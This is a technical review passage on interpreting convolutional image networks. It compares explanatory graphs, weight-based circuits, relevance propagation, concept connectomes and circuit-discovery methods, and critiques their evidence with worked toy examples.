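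| VAE-GAN encoder | All three convolutional layers | 52, 26, 13 |

Each of the four VGG-16 layers has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes. All but the 10,240 in the top layer have 15 parents, which makes 768,000 edges. For a 224×224-pixel image, the four layers have about a million units, or roughly 16 for every node. Zhang and Zhu describe the graph as a compression of tens of millions of units into tens of thousands of nodes, but that unit count fits VGG-16 only if we include all of its convolutional layers. A graph of this size is still too large for a person to read as a whole, and the published drawing of one shows only 1 percent of the nodes and 10 percent of their edges.

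### Are nodes more consistent than filters?

If the method works, a node should mark the same part in every image more reliably than the whole filter does. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four networks they had trained on CUB200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. Their main measure was location instability, which is how much a pattern's distance from the bird's head, back and tail varies between images. For each network, they took the 500 nodes with the highest scores and located each one in the 20 images where it scored highest. They did the same for the 500 filters with the strongest responses, using the highest peak in each map as the filter's location.

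| Network | Filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

Two older methods for finding recurring patterns scored 0.1341 and 0.2291, which is also worse than the nodes of any of the four networks.

These are large differences, but the comparison favours the nodes. The algorithm places each node so that its position relative to other patterns varies little, which is nearly the same property that location instability measures. It also matches a node only to peaks near its expected position, whereas a filter's highest peak can be anywhere, so even a node whose filter responded at random would look fairly stable if its expected position were always near the bird's head. There were also more nodes to select from, since the 500 best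 nodes of VGG-16 are less than 1 percent of the total, while the four layers have only 2,048 filters in total.

The researchers also had people rate the purity of nodes in the graph's second layer. A node's purity is the share of its strongest matches that show the same part. They compared the nodes with whole feature maps and with the highest peak in each map. Since there are many more nodes than filters, they also averaged purity over only as many nodes as the layer has filters, again choosing those with the highest scores. They report that nodes represented definite object parts, while filters mixed several parts.

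Raters look at the image itself, so their judgement is better evidence than a measure of distance. But it has a similar weakness, because patches from about the same place on a bird tend to show the same part whatever the filter detects. Fitting a graph to a network with random weights would be a useful control. If that graph's nodes were nearly as stable and pure, most of the improvement would come from restricting the position rather than from what the trained filters had learned.

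### Finding a head from three examples

In their third experiment, the researchers used the nodes to find a part that a person had named. The nodes have no names, so this required a way to connect them to a word such as "head". The researchers used an And-Or graph, a hierarchy in which an OR node takes the best of several alternatives and an AND node combines several components. It has four levels:

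1. The named part is an OR node, which chooses among several templates.
2. Each template is an AND node that combines many part patterns. The researchers used three templates per category, each based on one image in which the head was marked with a box.
3. Each part pattern is a node from the explanatory graph. It acts as an OR node here because it can be at any of several positions.
4. The units of the filter's feature map are those positions.

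To build a template, the method locates the nodes of the explanatory graph in the marked image. It then ranks them by

S_V · N(p_V | p*, σ²), with σ = 0.3 × image width

where S_V is the score of node V at its location p_V, and p* is the marked position of the head. The template keeps the K nodes with the highest values and the displacement from each of them to the head.

In a new image, the method finds each pattern, adds the stored displacement to its location, and averages the results. For example, a pattern at position 50 with a displacement of 20 gives a head position of 70, and another at 90 with a displacement of −24 gives 66, so the estimate is 68. A template's score is the sum of its patterns' scores, and the highest-scoring template determines the answer.

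Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others on 37 animal categories from three datasets, using a VGG-16 trained further on each category. All the methods had the same three marked heads per category. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true positions, scaled for size.

| Dataset | Categories | Explanatory graph | Best of the standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
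| CUB200-2011 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.233 |
| Pascal VOC Part | 6 | 0.177 | 0.244 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part | 30 | 0.125 | 0.184 |

An And-Or graph whose patterns were found using the part labels had errors of 0.092, 0.177 and 0.134, so the labels gave no advantage in finding patterns. This is good evidence that the unlabelled search finds useful patterns.

The graph had the lowest average error on each dataset, but not in every category. For cows in Pascal VOC Part, its error was 0.258, and five of the nine standard methods had lower errors. The best of them, with an error of 0.220, locates a part by selecting whole filters from a network, so splitting the filters gave no benefit there. In ILSVRC Animal-Part, at least one other method did better for turtles, dogs, zebras, swine, hippos and elephants. The widest gap was for elephants, where a standard object detector had an error of 0.125 and the graph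 had 0.174.

A stricter test counts an answer as correct only if the estimated and true boxes have an IoU (the overlap divided by the combined area) of at least 0.5. The graph again had the best averages, with 39.1 percent correct on ILSVRC Animal-Part against 31.9 percent for the next best method, and 20.3 against 15.5 percent on Pascal VOC Part. But other methods beat it in 12 of the 30 ILSVRC categories and three of the six Pascal categories, including cows, where it got 8.2 percent correct and the best detector got 18.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method is at a disadvantage in this test because it finds only the centre of a part and doesn't carefully model its size.

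The experiment shows that the nodes together carry reliable information about where parts are, but it does not show that each node detects one part. The size of K makes it doubtful that the individual nodes all stand for heads. K was 10 percent of all nodes for two of the datasets and 40 percent for Pascal VOC Part, or about 6,100 and 24,600 nodes per template, so many of these patterns must lie outside the head. Such patterns can still help locate it. A node 0.3 image widths from the head's centre keeps 61 percent of the weight it would have at the centre, and a pattern on the shoulder is useful if its displacement from the head is stable. Averaging over thousands of patterns also cancels many individual errors. The head may also be an easy case, since the interpretable filters of Zhang, Wu and Zhu, each trained to detect a single part, mostly learned heads.

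### What the graph shows about filters

Zhang and colleagues set out to find how many types of pattern each filter responds to. Their graph can't show this directly because they choose the number of nodes per filter in advance. Every filter in the thirteenth layer of VGG-16 gets 20 nodes, whether it responds to one part or to ten. The experiments suggest that mixed filters, which respond to more than one part, are common. Estimating how many parts a typical filter responds to would require varying the number of nodes to find the point where adding more stops improving the fit.

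Even if a filter had the right number of nodes, they would not exactly match the different things it detects, because the method separates responses by position. A filter that responds only to wheels needs two nodes on cars seen from the side, one for the front wheel and one for the rear, although it detects a single kind of thing. The opposite error occurs when a filter responds to two unrelated things that appear in the same place. For example, hats and hair are both at the top of the head, so the method will probably assign a filter's responses to both to one node. The graph is therefore best at separating the parts a filter detects when they are far apart on the object, such as a head and a tail.

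The edges record which patterns recur together and at what displacement. In the researchers' example, the ear and face of a horse move around the image but keep their positions relative to each other. Patterns in low layers are mostly small, simple shapes, which the graph links to the larger parts they belong to. According to Zhang and Zhu, each node describes a pattern shared by hundreds or thousands of training images, but any one image activates only a small subset of the nodes. Like the number of nodes, the number of edges is not a finding, since every node below the top layer gets 15 parents even if three would predict its position just as well. An edge does not necessarily correspond to a step in the network's computation.

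The dummy component collects the responses that the method leaves out. Some come from the background, and others come from textures such as fur or grass, which activate a filter over a wide area without a stable peak. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating a filter's texture patterns remains difficult. "Noise" here means only that a response has no stable position, and the network may still rely on it. In the toy network with the linear head, the dog score was −wheel + 3·fur. Fur is the most important evidence for a dog in that network, yet an explanatory graph might assign most of the fur filter's responses to the dummy component.

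### The missing step to the class score

The explanatory graph covers only convolutional layers. For VGG-16, the graph's top layer describes the last convolutional layer, so the three dense layers are left out. For ResNet-50, the graph stops one convolution earlier, at 512 feature maps that the final convolution turns into the 2,048 maps the head averages. The same research group later used a decision tree to study the dense layers.

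The graph does not record how much weight a part has for a class. A node's score combines the strength of a response with how well its position fits, and neither the score nor the edges depend on how the head uses the response. In a network with average pooling, a response's score in the graph can be unrelated to its contribution to the class score. In the worked example, the peaks at 72 and 130 are equally strong, so they contribute equally to the filter's average and thus to the class score, but the graph keeps one and treats the other as noise.

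The graph also leaves out evidence against a class. It describes patterns that are present on an object, so it cannot represent a part whose presence lowers the score. In the toy network's linear head, fur lowers the car score by 1, but a graph learned from photographs of cars would contain patterns for wheels and windows but none for fur.

The choice of networks also limits the results. Before building most of the graphs for VGG-16 and the residual networks, the researchers trained the network further to distinguish one category, such as cats, from background images. This probably made its filters more specific to the parts of that animal than they would be in a network with 1,000 classes. The researchers later built a graph for a VGG-16 that recognised six kinds of animal, and its nodes usually represented parts that several of the animals shared. Shared nodes make it harder to explain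 a choice between classes, because a node that represents the eyes of both cats and dogs doesn't show why the network classified an image as a cat.

No experiment measured how much of the class score the nodes account for. The closest evidence is a visual comparison with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that matter most to a class score. Zhang and colleagues mapped the highest-scoring half of the nodes and observed that they covered all parts of the object fairly evenly, while Grad-CAM concentrated on the most distinctive parts. They present this even coverage as an advantage, and it is useful for listing an object's parts, but it means that the graph does not show which parts led the network to choose a class.

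A network can also represent a part well but hardly use it to compute a class score. Zhang and Zhu describe a network trained to detect lipstick on faces. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, barely changed the lipstick score, because the network relied on other features that usually accompany lipstick, such as the eyes. An explanatory graph of such a network could contain an excellent node for the mouth, and a reader would naturally assume that the score depended on the mouth.

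Zhang and colleagues call the graph "a rough representation of the CNN, rather than an accurate reconstruction". One of their experiments comes close to measuring how rough it is. To visualise the patterns in an image, they kept only the responses assigned to the highest-scoring 10 percent of nodes and set the rest to zero. A second network then reconstructed images from the filtered maps, producing pictures of the animal with little of the background. If they had instead passed these maps through the remaining layers of the original network, the change in the class score would have shown how much the score depended on the removed responses. Setting so many responses to zero might produce maps unlike those of any real image, so the test would also need a comparison that keeps the same number of responses, chosen at random.

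## What a link between two filters means

An edge in the explanatory graph records that two patterns tend to occur together at a stable displacement. Two filters can also be linked because one has a large weight into the other, or because ablating (silencing) one changes the other. A weight is a fixed setting of the network, while the effect of silencing a filter is measured in an experiment on particular images. Researchers have built graphs and circuits from all three kinds of link, and these can look alike even when the links mean different things.

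### How the three kinds of link come apart

Suppose a layer has filters for wheels, windows, car bodies and fur, and a car filter in the next layer computes

car filter = ReLU(window + body − 2·fur − 1)

Suppose also that every photograph in a collection shows either a whole car or no part of one. The wheel, window and body filters each output 1 on the car photographs and the fur filter outputs 0, so the car filter outputs 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1.

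| Earlier filter | Fires together with the car filter | Weight into the car filter | Car filter after silencing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Always | 0 | 1 |
| Window | Always | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | Never | −2 | 1 |

An explanatory graph would probably link the wheel filter and the car filter, because they always fire together on the images in the collection. They do so only because cars have wheels. No weight connects the two filters, and silencing the wheel filter does not change the car filter's output. A photograph of a bicycle, or of a car with its wheels hidden behind a hedge, would make one filter fire without the other, but the collection contains no such photographs.

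The effect of a link depends on the image as well as the weight. The fur filter has the largest weight in magnitude, but silencing it has no effect on the car photographs because it doesn't respond to them. In a photograph of a dog leaning out of a car, the fur filter responds with 1 and the car filter gives ReLU(1 + 1 − 2 − 1) = 0. Silencing the fur filter raises the car filter's output to 1.

Silencing a filter can also affect filters it has no direct weight into. An edge filter several layers before the car filter has no weight into it, but silencing the edge filter may weaken the window filter's response and, in turn, the car filter's.

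### Reading a car detector from its weights

In the circuits described by Olah and colleagues, the links are the network's weights. In a convolutional layer, the link between two filters is a grid of weights, one for each relative position, so a 5×5 filter has 25 weights for each filter in the layer below. A response of the earlier filter raises the later filter's response where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative.

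Filter 447 in mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1, detects cars. In the layer below, the three filters with the largest weights into it respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. These weights can favour windows above wheels. Suppose, for example, that the weight for windows is 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. A window above a wheel then gives 1 + 1 = 2, while a wheel above a window gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The filter can therefore distinguish a car from the same parts in the wrong order.

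In *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues studied the same kind of grid by generating an image for each position that matched the combined weights of all the input filters there. The images for the car detector showed window-like shapes above wheel-like shapes. This method uses more than the three largest weights, but it can fail when one position responds to several unrelated things.

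Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate filters for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each group inhibits the other through negative weights. Later filters respond to heads facing either way. A graph of patterns that occur together would not show this inhibition, because the two groups rarely respond to the same head.

The best evidence that researchers can read weights in this way comes from curve detectors in an earlier layer. Their positive weights follow the shape of the curve, so each position responds to a short piece of it, and their weights for curves in the opposite orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues used this reading to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

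The car circuit becomes harder to follow after mixed4c because the network spreads the car feature over several filters that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than passing it to another pure car filter. Olah and colleagues regard this as a case of superposition, which makes individual weights difficult to interpret. If two filters have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them the network uses.

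Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights, but each filter also has many small ones, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much of the computation depends on these.

### Multiplying weights across layers

In much of InceptionV1, a set of 1×1 filters condenses the previous layer's maps into a smaller number, and larger filters take the condensed maps as input. Since the condensed maps are often polysemantic, researchers prefer to calculate the link between the wider layers on either side. They multiply the weights along each path and add up the products, which gives the expanded weights. If filter A has a weight of 2 into filter B, and B has a weight of 3 into C, this path contributes 6. If A also reaches C through D, with weights of 1 and −4, the expanded weight from A to C is 6 − 4 = 2.

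The weights that Olah and colleagues present are expanded in this way across one ReLU, which the calculation ignores. Voss and colleagues extend the method to several layers and give an example where ignoring the ReLU leads to the wrong answer. Some filters detect the boundary of an object by looking for fine detail on one side and a lack of it on the other. A simplified version, with inputs for fine detail on the left and on the right, is

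P = ReLU(left − right)

Q = ReLU(right − left)

boundary = P + Q

The expanded weight from "left" to "boundary" is 1 − 1 = 0, even though "left" affects "boundary". If there is fine detail only on the left, silencing "left" reduces the boundary filter's output from 1 to 0. If there is fine detail on both sides, silencing "left" raises the output from 0 to 1. So "left" can excite or inhibit the boundary filter, depending on the image, and the expanded weight averages the two effects to 0. As one solution, Voss and colleagues suggest measuring the link on a particular image.

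### Tracing a class score back to the parts

Concept relevance propagation measures links on one image at a time, starting from a class score. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It works as follows:

1. Choose an image and a class. The class score is the amount to divide, called relevance.
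2. Divide the relevance of each output among its inputs, in proportion to how much each input added to it.
3. Do the same in the layer below, and continue down to the image.
4. To study a particular filter, set the relevance of all other filters in its layer to zero before continuing downwards.

If input i has response a_i and a weight of w_ij into output j, its share of the relevance R_j is

R_i←j = (a_i · w_ij / Σ_i a_i · w_ij) · R_j

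Adding up these shares over all positions in the two feature maps gives a single number for the link between two filters, for one image and one class. In one example, a VGG-16 correctly recognised a bird called a bee-eater, partly through a filter that responds to animals on branches. This filter's relevance came mainly from filters for horizontal wood and colourful feathers in the layers below.

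The shares at each layer add up to the class score, but they don't predict the effect of silencing a filter. The toy network's dense head computed h = ReLU(wheel + window − 1) and a car score of 2h. For an image with both parts, the score is 2, and all of it is assigned to h. The wheel and the window each add 1 to h, and the formula has no term for the bias, so each receives half of the relevance, or 1. But silencing either part lowers the score by 2.

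Filters that respond in similar places can still differ in their relevance to a class. Achtibat and colleagues examined four filters in a late layer of a VGG-16 that respond to buttons and keys. On an image of a remote control, all four responded in similar places. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons received positive relevance, a filter for keyboard layouts received negative relevance, and the fourth received none. On an image of a laptop, the keyboard filter received positive relevance for the class "laptop", while the round-button filters received negative relevance. The fourth filter mattered for typewriter keyboards. Someone who recorded only which filters fire together could conclude that the four are interchangeable, although the network uses them to tell these classes apart.

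The Visual Concept Connectome describes a whole class instead of a single image, and its nodes are directions rather than single filters. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) introduced it in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, partly because they found that earlier graphs of object parts had no meaningful edge weights.

To find the nodes, the researchers pass 50 images of a class through the network and group neighbouring positions with similar responses in the highest layer. This divides each image into regions, which they subdivide using the responses of the layer below, and so on downwards. For each region, they blank out the rest of the image, run the result through the network again, and average the responses over all positions. They then cluster regions with similar averages across images, and the centre of each cluster is a concept.

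The next step is to measure the edges between concepts in different layers. For each earlier concept, the researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish its regions from random images, which gives a direction v that points towards the concept. For each region x of a later concept, they calculate S(x), the rate at which the later response approaches the centre of its cluster when the earlier response moves a little in direction v. The edge is the share of regions for which this rate is positive:

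edge = (number of regions with S(x) > 0) / (number of regions)

If the response moves closer in 45 of 50 regions, the edge is 0.9. The edge measures how consistent an influence is, not how strong. A concept with a tiny positive influence in every region gets an edge of 1, while one with a large positive influence in half the regions and a tiny negative influence in the rest gets 0.5. A concept with no systematic influence would also get about 0.5, so the researchers repeat the test with 20 sets of random images and drop edges that aren't statistically significant.

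For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, the connectome contains a concept of a wheel on the road, built from concepts of wheels and asphalt one layer earlier. In the last convolutional layer, one concept covers tow trucks and another covers the background, such as roads and trees, and both have strong edges to the class. Across the networks and classes studied, the number of concepts fell to about two in the last layer, typically an object and its background.

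Kowal and colleagues checked the nodes by suppressing one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers, and found that accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. They checked the edges by comparing the average strength of the paths from a concept to the class with the class scores of the concept's regions, and found a positive correlation. The second check is weaker than it looks because they summed the regions' scores instead of averaging them, so a concept with more regions can get a higher total even if its regions are no more typical of the class.

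### Searching for a circuit from example images

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a few images that show a concept, which doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. They call their method cross-layer attribution. For a filter m in one layer and a filter n in the next, the link on a given image is

score(m, n) = |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

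where a_m is the response of filter m, ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of filter n's response, and the derivative is how fast this size changes as a_m changes. The score is high only if the earlier filter responds strongly and the later one is sensitive to it.

The researchers average these scores over the example images. They choose the k filters in the first layer with the highest total scores, then the k filters in the next layer with the strongest links to those, and so on upwards. Then they go back and forth through the layers, reselecting each layer's filters by their links to the chosen filters in the neighbouring layer, until the selection stops changing. They acknowledge that using the same k for every layer is a limitation, since a concept may need many filters in one layer and few in another.

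With 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars and k = 5, the method found all four filters of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. It also found other car filters in each of the three layers it covered. One of these layers is mixed4d, just after the car detector, where Olah and colleagues had emphasised that the network spreads the car feature over dog filters. The network may well have more direct routes for cars than their account suggests.

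To test whether such circuits affect the network's answers, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset of images that each contain one of 20 pairs of objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They trained InceptionV1 further to classify the images by pair. They then looked for a circuit for each single object and cut the links between its first two layers by zeroing the circuit's filters in the first layer and restoring every filter outside the circuit in the second layer to its normal response. In the second layer, the change therefore affected only the circuit's own filters.

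Cutting the links of filters chosen at random or for their large weights hardly affected accuracy. Choosing the filters with the strongest responses had a clear effect, and choosing them by cross-layer attribution had a much larger one. The last two methods yielded quite different filters, so some filters must respond strongly to an object without influencing the answer much. When the researchers cut the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer. The circuit apparently carried information about the car but not about the shoe.

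This is good evidence that large weights are a poor way to select filters, but it doesn't undermine the interpretation of the car detector, because Olah and colleagues started from a filter they already knew detected cars. The network was also unusually favourable for finding separate circuits, since it was trained to recognise the two objects in every image.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, divide the network's response to an image into many small circuits. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 in ResNet-50, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for clocks. The method builds each circuit from the bottom up:

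1. Choose a filter whose response to the image is in the top 1 percent of its responses to all images. This is the root of the circuit.
2. Silence the root and measure how much the response of each filter in the next layer falls.
3. Compare the images that most strongly activate the root with those that most strongly activate each of these filters.
4. Link the root to the filters that score high enough on both measures.
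5. Repeat the procedure from each newly linked filter until there are no more links to add.

The measure in step 2 is the Neuron Sensitivity Score. If silencing filter c lowers the response of filter i by d_i, the score is

S_NS(c, i) = max(0, d_i) / Σ_j max(0, d_j)

where the sum covers all filters j in the next layer. For example, if three filters go from 5 to 3, from 4 to 3 and from 1 to 2, the falls are 2, 1 and −1, and the scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The researchers keep only scores that are exceptionally high compared with the rest.

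The measure in step 3 is the Semantic Flow Score. If T_c and T_i are the sets of images that most strongly activate the two filters, it is

S_SF(c, i) = |T_c ∩ T_i| / |T_c|

If 6 of the root's top 10 images are also among the other filter's top 10, the score is 0.6. The two filters are linked only if their score is above the average for the layer.

A link in these circuits therefore requires both that one filter affects the other and that the two tend to respond to the same images. In the example at the start of this section, the wheel filter would have a perfect Semantic Flow Score with the car filter but a Neuron Sensitivity Score of 0, so the method would correctly leave the link out. The method also counts any rise in response after a filter is silenced as 0, so the circuits contain no inhibitory links. It would leave out the link from the fur filter, even for the photograph of a dog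 in a car, because silencing that filter raises the car filter's response.

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by removing all their filters and measuring the mean class score over 100 images. For comparison, they removed the same number of filters at random, and the same number from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Random filters removed | Filters outside the circuits removed |
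|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In ResNet-50, removing the circuits lowered the score by 10.76, about seven times as much as removing random filters. The difference was much smaller in MobileNetV3, where removing the circuits lowered the score by 4.39 and removing random filters lowered it by 2.33. The circuits clearly contain filters that matter for the class score. But the method starts from filters that respond unusually strongly to the image, and removing such filters would probably lower the score a good deal even if all the links were wrong. A better control would remove filters that respond just as strongly but aren't in the circuits.

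The researchers tested the links separately in the last block of ResNet-50 by removing or adding them in order of sensitivity score. Removing the highest-ranked links steadily reduced performance, and adding them increased it. The links found by cross-layer attribution had a slightly larger effect. Kwon and colleagues point out that their own method has a different aim, since it separates the concepts in an image instead of combining them in one circuit.

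### Which links reach the class score

Only two of these methods include a link to the class score.

| Method | What it links | What a link measures | Link to the class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | Part patterns | Stable displacement | No |
| Reading weights (car circuit) | Filters | Weight at each position | No |
| Concept relevance propagation | Filters | Share of a class score on one image | Yes, through every layer |
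| Visual Concept Connectome | Directions | Share of regions with a positive influence | Yes, in a single step |
| Cross-layer attribution | Filters | Response times sensitivity | No |
| Granular Concept Circuits | Filters | Effect of silencing, with shared top images | No |

The granular circuits for ResNet-50 end in the last convolutional block, just before the average pooling and the dense layer. The experiments measured the class score, but the circuits don't show how their last filters affect it. Kwon and colleagues tested this effect on one photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 had mistaken for a soccer ball. They silenced or doubled the filters of each circuit in the last block and recorded the score for "schipperke". The score rose when they silenced a circuit related to soccer balls, and also when they doubled one related to the dog. For a network with a linear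 head, researchers could also extend such circuits by including the weight of each last filter for each class.

The connectome crosses the entire head with one edge. In VGG-16 this edge spans all three dense layers, so it can show that wheels tend to raise the score for "tow truck" but not whether they do so only in combination with another part. ResNet-50's head is linear, so a step in direction v changes the class score by the same amount for every image. For any one direction, the share of regions with a positive influence must therefore be 0 or 1, and values in between can come only from averaging over repeated runs. The head's weights would give more information than this share.

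Concept relevance propagation is the only one of these methods that traces the score through each dense layer. But the shares it assigns don't predict what removing a part would do.

### Can a circuit work alone?

Most of the tests so far removed a circuit and measured the damage. This can show that a circuit is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. In the toy network's dense head, for example, the wheel is necessary for the car score, but a wheel alone scores 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of language models, tests the two properties separately. It tests sufficiency by replacing the values on connections outside the circuit with values from other inputs, and necessity by keeping only the part of the network outside the circuit. It also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

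Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) apply the test of sufficiency to vision transformers in *Seeing Through Circuits*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them with components that each add their output to a shared running total. A link in their circuits is a connection from one component to another or to the class scores, so the circuits cover the whole route to the answer. They call a circuit faithful if

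M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

where M is the accuracy, E is the set of all connections, E_C is the set in the circuit, and ε is the largest loss they will accept.

To find a circuit, the researchers pair each image with a copy in which another program painted over the object. They go through the connections one by one and replace each connection's value with its value for the painted copy. If this hardly changes the class's score relative to the other classes, they leave the connection out of the circuit. Using values from a realistic copy instead of zeros partly addresses Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deletion tests. For ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the circuits had nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 percent of the connections.

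None of the automated methods for filters described above had to pass this test, but Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) have since applied it to convolutional networks in *Certified Circuits*. They zeroed every filter outside a circuit at the end of each residual block of ResNet-101 and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class. The full network classified 78 percent of the images correctly. Circuits from a standard method reached 83 percent accuracy with 70 percent of the filters, and circuits from their own method reached 95 percent with 34 percent.

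The circuits are more accurate than the full network, probably because each one only has to recognise images of its own class, and removing filters that support other classes makes this easier. A circuit that answered "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The figures also imply that the circuits disagree with the full network on at least 17 percent of images, so they are less faithful to it than their accuracy suggests. Żukowska and colleagues also score each circuit on its own class, but they report that combining the circuits of two classes is enough to tell the two apart, which a circuit that always gave the same answer couldn't do.

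Circuits also depend on the example images used to find them. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for the same class from different samples of images shared only 60 to 80 percent of their combined connections. They suggest that the network has several overlapping ways to compute the same answer. To reduce this dependence, Anani and colleagues run the search 1,000 times, giving each example image a 60 percent chance of being left out of each run, and keep only the filters chosen in more than 95 percent of runs. They can then say with 99.9 percent confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example image would leave the circuit unchanged.

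For the class "digital watch", the filters that failed this test mostly responded to hands and wrists, and the circuit was more accurate without them. Anani and colleagues regard these filters as spurious, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the concept of a watch. But if ResNet-101 relies partly on wrists to recognise watches, an accurate explanation of its class score has to include these filters.

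## How a single output layer adds up filters

In a network like ResNet-50, the weights of the single dense layer after average pooling directly specify the last link between filters and class scores.

### An exact sum

Let f_k(i, j) be the response of filter k at position (i, j) in the last convolutional layer, and let N be the number of positions, which is 49 in ResNet-50. The score of class c is

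s_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · F_k, with F_k = (1/N) Σ_ij f_k(i, j)

where b_c is the bias of the class and w_ck is the weight of filter k for it. The contribution of filter k is w_ck · F_k. Setting F_k to zero changes the score by exactly this amount, whatever the other filters do, which is not true of a head with several dense layers.

The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can also add up the filters at each position first and then average over the positions:

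s_c = b_c + (1/N) Σ_ij M_c(i, j), with M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_ck · f_k(i, j)

The grid M_c is the class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced to show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. Suppose each filter in the toy network with the linear head (car = 2·wheel + window − fur) produces a 2×2 map. The wheel filter responds with 4 at the lower left, the window filter responds with 4 at the upper right, and all other responses are 0. The wheel and window maps each average 1, so the car score is 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. The class activation map for "car" has 2 × 4 = 8 at the lower left, 4 at the upper right and 0 elsewhere, and its average is also 3.

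Each class has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around birds, with a network that had not been trained on boxes. The box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 41 percent of photographs, compared with 5.5 percent by chance.

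They also ranked the filters by their weight for each class. Filters for dog faces and body fur ranked near the top for "Lakeland terrier", and filters for sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked near the top for "living room". The weights are the same for every image, but a filter adds nothing to the class score of an image in which it doesn't respond, even if its weight is large.

### What the sum leaves open

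The sum shows how the output layer uses each filter, but not what the filter detects. If a filter responds to both heads and legs, the sum gives its exact contribution to the class score but doesn't show which of them was in the image.

The sum also doesn't show how a response arose. The car filter from the earlier example responds only to a window and a body together, but if it is in the last convolutional layer, the head just adds its response to the others. A bright spot in a class activation map doesn't prove that the pixels beneath it caused the response, since each position in the map depends on a wide area of the image.

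A filter's contribution to one class score can also be misleading about its effect on the choice between classes. In the toy network, fur has a weight of −1 for "car" and 3 for "dog". If we add 2 to both weights, they become 1 and 5. Fur now appears to be evidence for a car, but every image keeps the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between scores and the two weights still differ by 4. The problem is milder in practice because training usually penalises large weights, which pulls each filter's average weight across the classes towards zero.

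### Selecting a few filters for each image

ResNet-50 has 2,048 contributions to each score, which is too many to read. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, look for a few that are enough to reproduce the network's answer. Their method, which they call VisionLogic, treats each input to the final dense layer as a feature. In ResNet-50, a feature is the average response of one filter. The method has five steps:

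1. Calculate each feature's contribution to the score of the predicted class, and sort the features from the largest contribution to the smallest.
2. Start every class at its bias. Add the features in this order, each time updating the scores of all classes.
3. Stop as soon as the predicted class has the highest score. The features added so far are the selected features.
4. For each class, collect the training images in which a feature was selected, and take its lowest response among them as its threshold. The feature counts as active in any image of that class where it reaches the threshold. (For features with negative responses, the threshold is the highest response.)
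5. For each feature that is both selected and active, find a region of the image that deactivates the feature when blurred.

To find the region in step 5, the researchers use Grad-CAM to make a heat map for the feature instead of the class. They draw boxes around the areas with at least 60 percent of the map's maximum value and blur them. If the feature stays active, they lower the cut-off in steps of 5 percentage points, down to 10 percent, and then try again with a second kind of heat map.

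They applied the method to four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, including two convolutional ones. They set the thresholds on training images and tested them on 50,000 new images.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Features entering the dense layer | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Median active features per image | 2 | 9 |
| Median selected features per image | 1 | 4 |
| Selections on new images that had a threshold for that class | 99.5% | 98.9% |
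| Of these, share that reached the threshold | 98.9% | 98.4% |

The medians were the same for training images and new images. The last row is high almost by construction. If a feature was selected in 100 training images, its threshold is the lowest of those 100 responses, and another response from the same distribution has only a 1 in 101 chance of being lower, whatever the feature detects. Geng and colleagues, however, regard the last two rows as strong evidence that the thresholds generalise.

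Many classes share features. One ConvNeXt feature was among those selected for at least 1 percent of each class's training images in 534 classes, and for at least 5 percent in 465 classes. A feature that helps to explain half of all classes is unlikely to represent a part of one kind of object. It may detect something very general or several unrelated things. One ResNet-50 feature, for example, responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. A feature with a high average weight across classes would also come early in the sorting for many of them, even if it did little to distinguish them.

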